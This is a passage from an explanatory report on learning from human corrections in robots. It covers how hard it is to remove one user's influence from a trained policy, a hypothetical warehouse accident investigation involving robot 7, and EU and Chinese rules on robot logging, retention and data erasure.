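Here a_robot is what the robot would have done, a_user is what the user wants and α is the strength of the correction. With α = 0.3, 70% of the recorded movement is the robot's own.

A hypothetical robot arm reaches 40 centimeters into a shelf. Ben wants it to reach 50 and nudges it with α = 0.3, so the log records 43. If Ann had earlier taught the arm to reach 46, the same kind of nudge from Ben would be logged as 47.2. That correction would be logged under Ben's name but include 4.2 of the 6 centimeters Ann added, and deleting all of Ann's data would not remove them.

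At this strength, replay produced a policy 1.50 noise floors from the counterfactual policy in the delivery task and 1.69 in the arm task. None of the methods that Pathak and Krishna tried recovered the counterfactual policy. In the delivery task, replay removed as much of a user's influence as noise allowed only when the nudges were very weak (α = 0.1) or close to takeovers (α = 0.8 and above).

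The log records the robot's intended movement, so an operator can subtract it to isolate each push, then add the push to what the replayed policy would have done. This did worse than plain replay at every strength. Pathak and Krishna also tried a version that used the scripted users' true preferences, which no real operator knows. For nudges of up to 0.3, it removed 43% to 64% of the leftover habits but hardly changed the distance between the policies. Most of the remaining error came from which situations the other users had corrected. The removed user had changed where the robot went, so the log lacks the corrections others would have made in places the robot never reached.

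### Habits that the replay buffer keeps alive

An operator might stop using one person's corrections and let the other users retrain the robot. Pathak and Krishna tested this with a user, H, who put objects down outside the goal area and preferred the gap that everyone else avoided. In the delivery task, the bad placements faded within eight more rounds of training.

The robot's tendency to use H's gap did not fade completely. When H left, the robot's share of trips through that gap was 0.66 above that of the counterfactual policy. The difference fell to 0.18 after two rounds but was still 0.10 after eight. H's old corrections were in the replay buffer, and every update trained on them again. When the team deleted them and changed nothing else, the difference after eight rounds was 0.01, in a comparison that used ten seeds. When the remaining users disagreed about the gap, the tendency faded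 whether or not the old corrections stayed in the buffer.

The team also tried to remove H-like influence from a finished policy. Training the arm's policy to fit one user's corrections less closely lowered its task success from 76% to 54%. Giving each user a separate adapter and then deleting one lowered it to 2%, because the adapters had come to depend on each other during training.

Other edits do less damage, but a repaired robot may still carry traces of the data. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm to move a cup using 130 demonstrations, 30 of which taught it to let go in the wrong place and tip the target over. They then edited the policy toward the good demonstrations. The edited robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, while a policy retrained without the bad data succeeded in all 20.

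A membership test, which checks whether a policy fits certain examples suspiciously well, still perfectly separated the 30 removed demonstrations from similar ones the policy had never seen. It scored 1.000, the same as before the edit, compared with 0.639 for retrained policies. Li and colleagues conclude that such an audit can refute a claim of deletion but can't certify one. Pathak and Krishna found only faint traces, and only in the arm task with nudges, but their networks were much smaller, so their results may understate what a large policy retains.

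### Naming who taught a behavior

The same log could help an auditor find out who taught a robot something. Pathak and Krishna defined the true influence of user v on a behavior b as

I_v = b(deployed policy) − b(π₋ᵥ),

where b might be the share of trips through the low gap. With one clearly harmful user among three, removing each by replay and measuring the change identified the harmful one in 85% to 95% of runs.

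With six users who had random preferences, replay ranked the users' influence poorly. Its average correlation with the true ranking was 0.25 when users took over and 0.32 when they nudged. Counting how many of each user's corrections pushed in the relevant direction did about as well, at 0.24 and 0.25, and required no training, whereas replay took about 18,000 training steps. Replay was better at identifying the most influential user, but it was right only 45% to 50% of the time.

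Some of this error may come from the reference values. The team measured each user's true influence with a single rerun and did not test how much the result would vary with another seed. The correlation also differed by behavior, at 0.56 for the choice of gap and about 0.1 for speed.

The policies in this study were small networks that received positions instead of camera images. The users were scripted, with fixed preferences and one way of correcting each. In the arm task, learning from corrections made the robot worse overall. Results for a warehouse VLA with real workers could differ in either direction. The case for keeping order and seeds in the log seems solid, since replay is impossible without them. The exact percentages probably won't hold in other settings.

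### The investigation of robot 7

The investigators start with the log, then interview people. The hash for the last episode identifies P-212, and the other stored state matches that in the update record. The recording should continue past the emergency stop. *RoboLineage* describes software that records a final segment after an interrupted episode and links each outcome label to the frames it is based on. An auditor can use such a recording to check where the arm came to rest.

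Nine other robots ran P-212 that afternoon and made about 1,580 placements before 17:00. Suppose the summaries show that none of these passed the shelf edge. If the placements were independent, the investigators can be 95% confident that P-212 overreached on those robots less than once in 500 placements. The new weights alone would then be an unlikely explanation, and something about robot 7 was probably different.

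In the stored camera frames, robot 7's whole picture sits slightly lower from 12:50 onward, including the wall behind the shelf. The camera must have moved, because a moved shelf would not shift the wall. But robot 7 made about 70 placements with the tilted camera while it was still running P-211, and none of those passed the edge. From the log, the investigators now suspect that the accident required both the tilt and the update.

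Testing this requires the checkpoints. The technician has to leave the camera as it is and load P-212 from the server instead of letting robot 7 download P-213. The robot makes 100 placements under each of four conditions, with a dummy in the worker's place. The results below are invented and show how many placements passed the edge under each condition.

| Policy | Camera straightened | Camera as found |
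|---|---|---|
| P-211 | 0 | 2 |
| P-212 | 3 | 41 |

Reversing either change would have prevented most of the overreaching. Straightening the camera lowers the rate by 38 percentage points, and restoring P-211 lowers it by 39. These reductions total 77 points, more than the original 41, so the investigators can't divide the cause into shares that add up to 100%.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a measure of responsibility that allows for this. Each cause gets the degree 1 / (|X| + |W|), where X is the smallest set of events that had to be different to avert the outcome and W is the set of other events that must stay fixed for this to work. Here, changing either the update or the tilt would have averted the accident with nothing else held fixed, so each gets a degree of 1. If either had been enough to cause the accident without the other, each would get ½. Du and Chen stress that these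 degrees are not shares and need not add up to one. Their strongest guarantees require software that behaves exactly the same way on every run, which a physical arm doesn't, so the trials support only a statistical version of those guarantees.

The investigators have to run the trials rather than ask a vision-language model what went wrong. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) compared such models' answers with repeated simulated runs, with and without visual disturbances such as fog, blur or a changed camera view. When several disturbances occurred together, leading general-purpose models misjudged the benefit of removing one by 24 to 31 percentage points on average. A program trained for the purpose was off by 6 to 10 points, but it had learned from 2,500 labeled episodes for each robot policy, and no such data exists for P-212.

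The next step is to find out why P-212 was so sensitive to the tilt. Worker W-04's correction is the obvious candidate, since training drew on it more than on any other. It arrived at 10:12 on Tuesday and, if the server kept to Thursday's timetable, first entered training in that day's 14:00 update. By Thursday's 14:00 run it had already influenced six earlier versions, including the parent, P-211, so removing it from that run alone would not be a fair test. The investigators need to go back to P-205 and replay seven updates in order, which takes about 11 hours and 40 minutes. To separate the correction's effect from training noise, they might do this five times with it and five times without it, using different seeds. On one machine that takes nearly five days.

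If the policies trained without the correction no longer overreach with the tilted camera, the correction contributed to the overreaching. If they still overreach, the result is harder to interpret, because the workers push the arms partway, as in the nudging experiments. The corrections from Wednesday and Thursday may therefore contain some of the extra reach learned from W-04, and a replay would keep it.

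Nobody can find out what the other workers would have corrected if W-04 had not pushed robot 3's arm on Tuesday. The investigators can't establish whether P-211 would have struck the worker at 14:40. They can estimate that P-211 overreaches in about 2% of placements with the tilted camera, but they can't determine where the worker would have been standing. Unless another camera covered the aisle, they may never learn who or what knocked robot 7's camera.

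The log also omits anything people said to each other. For example, a supervisor may have told the staff on Tuesday to push boxes farther in. Du and Chen acknowledge that an auditor who has only the record cannot see influence outside the recorded channel. Any other reason for the correction will have to come from W-04.

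## What the law requires, and where it conflicts with privacy

The operator of robot 7 has kept its log by choice, but European law will require parts of such a log from 20 January 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety rules for machines sold or first used in the European Union. It replaces a directive from 2006, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from the workplace-safety organization EUROGIP. Robot 7's accident happened about ten weeks before the new rules take effect. To see how they would apply, suppose the operator buys ten identical robots in 2027 and the same accident happens that November.

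### What machines must record

Annex III of the Regulation contains the safety requirements. Point (f) of section 1.2.1 requires the manufacturer to build the control system so that a tracing log is enabled for five years after each upload of safety software. The log covers the versions uploaded since the machine went on sale and the data generated by any "intervention". The Regulation doesn't define that word, but section 1.1.9 uses it for legitimate or illegitimate access to a machine's hardware and software, so a technician who opens the controller intervenes, but a worker who pushes a robot's arm probably doesn't.

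A second duty applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying autonomy. If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the control system must be able to record data on how that software makes safety-related decisions, and must retain the data for one year.

Both sets of data serve "exclusively" to show that the machine conforms to Annex III, after a national authority has made a reasoned request. These clauses give no access to an insurer, an accident investigator or an injured worker. Read strictly, "exclusively" would stop even the manufacturer from using its own safety log to investigate an accident. For that reason, a looser reading seems more sensible, in which the word limits only what the law demands and the manufacturer may keep the same data for other purposes if privacy law allows it.

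Section 1.1.9 adds that a machine must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and make that information easily accessible at all times. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any modification of the installed software or its configuration. This duty isn't expressly limited to safety software, although a manufacturer could argue for that limit because the section is titled "Protection against corruption". The section sets no retention period.

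The Regulation also restricts learning. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor the people working with it may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this expressly includes changes during the learning phase. Ruling out every such change is hard for a network with billions of weights, because nobody can test every situation it might face. A manufacturer can make this easier by putting a fixed limit on what the policy can make the robot do. If separate, conventional software stops the arm at the shelf edge whatever the policy commands, retraining can't make the arm reach past it.

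Self-evolving machines must also stay within their "defined task and movement space". If the manufacturer set the shelf edge as the limit of robot 7's space, the robot's reach past that edge is evidence that it didn't conform.

### Does the 14:00 update count?

| Requirement | What it covers | How long | Does it cover the 14:00 update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of changes (1.1.9) | Interventions in software; changes to installed software or its configuration | Not stated | Very probably |
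| Tracing log (1.2.1) | Interventions; uploaded versions of safety software | Five years after upload | Only if the policy is safety software |
| Decision data (1.2.1) | Safety-related decisions in self-evolving machines | One year after collection | Only if the policy performs a safety function |
| Technical documentation (Article 10) | Evidence that the product conforms, including source code where relevant | At least ten years after sale or first use | Not clearly; the manufacturer writes it before sale |

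The Regulation does not settle whether P-212 is a new version of the robot's software. An engineer would say it is. A manufacturer might reply that weights are data, since section 1.1.9 mentions "software and data" separately, but that reply is weak when the new file changes how the arm moves. The Regulation's definition of source code excludes weights, because it covers only text in a programming language that people can understand.

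The word "uploaded" leaves a larger gap, because a robot that writes its own notes or trains an adapter on board may change a great deal without anyone uploading anything. The duty to collect evidence of modifications fits these robots better than the tracing log requirement.

For robot 7, though, the recording duties depend mostly on what the policy is for. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure may increase the risk. P-212 puts boxes on shelves. If a light barrier and a speed limiter protect the workers, the policy is outside both recording duties in section 1.2.1. If the manufacturer relies on the policy to keep the arm away from people, both duties apply. In the first case, the law could require a five-year log for the speed limiter, which never changed, but only some evidence that P-212 replaced P-211, kept for an unstated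 period.

Even a full tracing log may hold less than an investigator needs. Three updates per working day come to about 3,900 versions in five years. A list of their hashes and upload times would take up less than a megabyte and would seem to satisfy the law's wording, but nobody could rerun robot 7's movements from that list alone. Keeping the weights too would take about 23 terabytes for a policy with three billion weights, roughly what ten robots record in raw video in one shift.

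The decision data raises a similar problem. Suppose software detects people in the camera images and decides ten times a second whether to stop the arm. At 20 bytes per decision, a year of results takes up about 1.5 gigabytes per robot. But an entry that reads "no person detected" doesn't show whether a person was there. An authority needs the images to check that, and a year of raw video from three cameras takes up more than 600 terabytes per robot and shows everyone who walked down the aisle.

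### What "self-evolving" means

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" either. A narrow reading covers only machines that keep learning after deployment. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favors a broad reading that covers any model that acquired its behavior through training, even if its weights never change again. It reasons that learned behavior is hard to predict no matter when it was learned. Intertek includes image classifiers trained in advance and reinforcement-learning policies frozen after training. It relies on expert interpretations and cites no court ruling.

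The ordinary meaning of "evolving" favors the narrow reading, as does the Regulation's mention of a learning phase. The list of products that need third-party assessment supports the broad one. According to a European Parliament summary, the list includes safety components with self-evolving behavior "using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". Few manufacturers are likely to sell a safety component that retrains itself in use, given the ban on hazardous changes, so the narrow reading would leave that category nearly empty. Until an authority settles the question, a manufacturer takes less risk by following the broad reading for anything that protects people.

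Robot 7 counts as self-evolving under either reading, because its policy changes three times a day. The one-year duty therefore applies to its safety software, including a person detector whose weights never change. The disagreement matters more for a robot whose networks are all frozen, because the narrow reading requires no decision data for it. Robots like the A1, which adjusts its walk within a second using fixed weights, fall somewhere in between.

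The European Commission is writing a guide to the Machinery Regulation, and IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, tracks its progress in a running summary, *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. On 5 November 2026, the Commission's expert group endorsed a provisional chapter on section 1.1.9 and parts of 1.2.1, including the tracing log. In October, the editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI-based safety functions, where manufacturers would expect "self-evolving" to be explained. The finished guide will not be legally binding.

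### How the Digital Omnibus moved machinery

The EU's AI Act has its own logging rules for high-risk AI systems, which legislators originally meant to apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026 to avoid overlapping rules. It moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the Act's list of product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, while lawmakers put comparable requirements for Section B products into those products' own laws.

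For high-risk AI in machinery, the articles of the AI Act that still apply are Article 6(1), which defines when AI in a product is high-risk; Article 60a, on testing in real-world conditions; and Articles 102 to 112, which mainly amend other laws and deal with transition and review. The articles on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under official supervision, apply only once the law covering the product includes the high-risk requirements.

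The Commission must add those requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the member states' Council. The acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including logging, and its articles on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, and because Parliament and the Council have two months to object, the Commission would normally have to adopt them by early June. Until the acts apply, the Machinery Regulation's own requirements remain in force, and manufacturers may use any available AI Act standards to show conformity. EUROGIP cautions that the effect of the change will depend on what the acts contain.

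The Commission's list omits a duty that matters for robot 7. Article 26 of the AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but the Omnibus doesn't require the Commission to carry this duty over. The Machinery Regulation puts its duties mainly on manufacturers, but the warehouse operator's server holds the training draws and the workers' corrections. Keeping the records most useful to the investigators could therefore remain voluntary.

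The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component to cover components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. According to an introductory passage, AI intended solely for automation or convenience has no safety function. Robot 7's policy fails the first test because its purpose is to automate shelf stocking, but it may meet the second because its malfunction injured someone. The future rules could therefore cover a policy that today's section 1.2.1 leaves out, provided the robot also needs third-party assessment.

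### Robots outside the machinery rules

A rehabilitation robot that helps patients relearn to walk may be a medical device. Medical device law is still in Section A, so if the robot's AI is high-risk, the AI Act's logging articles apply to it directly from 2 August 2028. The Commission may limit some of these duties where medical device law already gives equal protection.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after sale and during use. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months unless other law, especially privacy law, provides otherwise. The AI Act covers more kinds of event than the Machinery Regulation's tracing log, which is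 limited to interventions and safety software, but its minimum retention period is a tenth as long.

The AI Act also has a rule for systems that keep learning. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, but Article 43 exempts changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. For the rehabilitation robot, the provider might state that retraining may alter the timing of each step, that the force on the patient's leg will stay below a set limit, and that every version must pass a certain test. An update within those bounds needs no new assessment, but the provider needs a test result for each version to prove that it stayed within them. The record of robot 7's 14:00 update would fail such a check for reach, because nobody measured it.

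Machinery law is less strict on this point. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Anyone who makes such a modification takes on a manufacturer's duties. A manufacturer that planned three updates a day might argue that none of them can be substantial, even though it could not have predicted what P-212 would do. This is a strained reading of "planned", but the definition doesn't require anyone to write down the permitted changes beforehand.

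The AI Act gives further relief to designs first sold before August 2028, applying to them only after a significant change in design. If a robot retrains every week, someone will have to decide whether enough retraining counts as a significant change in design.

Robots in homes may fall outside both laws. The European Union's machinery rules exclude household appliances for domestic use if EU laws on electrical or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner is a household appliance, and a humanoid that folds laundry might be one too. If such a robot's AI isn't high-risk, neither law requires it to keep a log, even though the person hurt in an accident at home may be the only witness. The machinery rules also exclude machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

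### Unfinished standards

Manufacturers normally look to technical standards for the details that a law leaves out. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a European draft, prEN 50742, which covers tracing logs and evidence collection and relates them to Annex III. For AI systems in general, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* still lists the international logging standard as a final draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version. A manufacturer preparing a robot for sale in January 2027 may therefore have to choose a log format before these standards are final.

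### China's plans for humanoid robots

China has proposed a mandatory standard on data recording for humanoid robots, but it imposes no logging duty yet because the industry ministry (MIIT) is still consulting on whether to start the project. On 2 December 2026, the ministry invited comments on proposals for nine mandatory standards (MIIT, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). The comment period runs from 3 to 9 December. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the nine concerns data recording and another concerns sensitive personal data.

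The proposed ethics standard would require both tracing and deletion. According to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), it would cover tracing responsibility and give each robot a unique code that nobody can alter. It would also require informed consent, automatic protection in private settings, deletion of data within time limits, and irreversible destruction of a robot's data when the owner scraps the robot.

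Zhou (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, describes an existing standard from June 2026 that gives each robot a 29-character identity code. More than 28,000 robots had received one by then. A company that replaces a key part must get authorization, link the code again and retest the robot. The steps Zhou describes are for parts, although a new control policy can change a robot's behavior more than a new motor can. The standard also requires all stored data to be erased before recycling. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee behind the standard, argues that without real-time, trustworthy data it is hard to tell whether an accident came from misuse or a defect.

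Erasing a robot's data when it is scrapped can destroy evidence of earlier safety problems. Suppose an owner scraps a robot in March, and in May another robot with the same policy injures someone. The first robot may have held records of months of near misses. A record of its versions and safety events stored elsewhere would survive, and it wouldn't need to include any video from inside the owner's home.

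### Homes and workplaces

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with information about identifiable people. Companies need a stated purpose, may collect only the information that purpose requires, and may not keep it longer than necessary. The EU's Omnibus confirms that privacy law still applies to personal data that companies process under the AI Act.

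Video from a home robot is the hardest case. If the robot uploads every episode from three cameras, as the robots in *SOP* do, the recordings may show medicine on a counter, letters on a table or a neighbor's child. The person who bought the robot may have agreed to this, but the neighbor probably hasn't. The robot could blur faces and crop out the rest of the room before uploading anything. The server would then train only on the edited video, and an auditor could repeat the training with exactly the same data. If the server trained on the original video and blurred it afterward, an auditor using the blurred copy would get different weights.

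At work, the corrections are personal data. The sample record for the 14:00 update replaces names with codes, but a colleague with Tuesday's shift plan could work out who was standing next to robot 3 at 10:12. The log also shows who corrects robots often, who pushes hard and who takes long breaks, so a manager could use it to rate staff. To prevent that, the operator could ask a body outside management, such as a works council, to hold the list that links codes to names and to release a name only after an accident.

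### A request for erasure

Suppose W-04 leaves the company the following spring and asks the operator to erase everything connected with the corrections. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure, but the exceptions include data a company must keep by law and data it needs for legal claims.

| What the operator holds | Reason to keep it | What deletion would cost |
|---|---|---|
| The name behind the code W-04 | An investigator may want to ask about the correction | Nobody could find the one person who knows the reason |
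| Video and movement from robot 3 | Training can't be repeated exactly without them | The seven-update replay would be impossible |
| W-04's entry in the update record | It shows whose data training used | Auditors couldn't tell who might have influenced P-212 |
| P-212 and later versions | Investigators can test them on a robot | Nobody could repeat the trials with the tilted camera |

The Machinery Regulation is a weak reason to refuse the whole request. It may require the operator's supplier to keep a list of software versions, but that tracing log does not have to include W-04's name or the video. The exception for legal claims is a stronger reason while a claim over the accident is a realistic prospect, but it no longer applies once the claim is settled or too late to bring. Deleting the files would not remove W-04's influence on the robot's policy.

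### Keeping a hash after deleting the data

The operator could delete the video and keep its hash. If the log's hash chain includes the hash of each video instead of the video itself, the rest of the log still passes its checks after the deletion. A later reader can still tell that episode R3-1110-0233 existed and that training used it 412 times. If W-04 or the injured worker has kept a lawful copy, the reader can use the hash to check that it matches the deleted video.

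But a hash can't restore the video, and it doesn't always hide what it replaced. Only eleven workers made corrections for P-212. Anyone with a staff list could hash each name and see which one matches. To prevent this, the operator can add a long random number, r, before hashing:

h = H(r, name)

As long as the operator keeps the secret value r safe, an authorized auditor can check a name against the hash h. If the operator deletes r, nobody can realistically test guesses, but the auditor can't check the name either. The hash then proves only that the log once had an entry there. Even if the operator keeps r safe, h may still be personal data in law, because someone can link it to a person.

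Backups make deletion harder, particularly on storage where old records can't be altered. The operator can encrypt each person's data with a separate key, then destroy that key to make every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies on disks that the operator can't edit. This works only if nobody has kept a decrypted copy, and the robot uses decrypted data whenever it trains from its replay buffer. The operator would therefore also have to remove that person's episodes from the buffer.

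### Trade secrets and access

Manufacturers have commercial as well as privacy reasons to keep a log closed. A competitor with P-212's weights could copy the policy, and the training settings and choice of episodes may have taken years to work out. The Machinery Regulation lets a national authority obtain source code or programming logic on a reasoned request if it needs them to check conformity. That provision doesn't mention weights, but manufacturers must also supply any other information needed to show that a machine conforms.

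For everyone except the safety authorities, access to the logs depends on other laws. The EU's Data Act governs who may obtain the data that machines generate (Stan, 2026, *China’s data regulator plans standards for embodied AI*). In general, a company that uses a connected machine can request the machine's data from whoever holds it, with protections for trade secrets. This helps the warehouse operator more than the injured worker, who may do better under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence.

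A company can often provide the evidence without revealing its secrets. An authority's engineer could run P-212 on a test robot at the operator's site and take away only the results. For a single disputed correction, an inclusion proof is enough. The company has a fair case for refusing to publish the weights, but a much weaker one for refusing to let an independent engineer test them.

### How long to keep what

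One reason to keep records for a long time is that nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. W-04's correction looked like hundreds of others when it was made. A slow fault may take months to injure anyone, and under the Product Liability Directive a person can in most cases bring a claim up to ten years after the product went on sale. Deleting records after a month may also protect whoever caused the harm, by removing the evidence. Since deletion can't be undone, keeping too much is the easier mistake to correct.

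But a leak can't be undone either. The case for minimal retention is that most recordings will never help an investigation, while each one can expose the people in it for as long as it exists. Thieves can steal video from a server, managers can find new uses for it, and a court can order its disclosure in a dispute unrelated to robots. An operator can't justify keeping every home recording for ten years just because one might be useful.

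These arguments concern different parts of the log. The update records preserve the most history with the least intrusion on privacy, so an operator could keep them for five to ten years, with names replaced by codes. The versions that robots actually loaded are worth keeping for as long as the operator can afford, because investigators can test them without any video of the workers. Their weights still pose some privacy risk, since a membership test can sometimes reveal whose demonstrations a policy learned from.

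Keeping ordinary training episodes for 90 days seems a reasonable starting point. That would cover drift that builds up over 20 working days and leave time to investigate a fault noticed soon afterward. It would not allow a full replay a year later. Raw video that never entered training could be deleted within days, except for the random sample kept to show normal behavior.

Deletion has to stop after an accident. If the emergency stop at 14:40 automatically preserves the last 90 days of episodes for all ten robots, the operator can't let an awkward recording expire while its lawyers consider what to do. Someone outside the company should decide when deletion resumes, because the operator could otherwise end the hold too early or use the accident as a reason to keep the workers' video forever.
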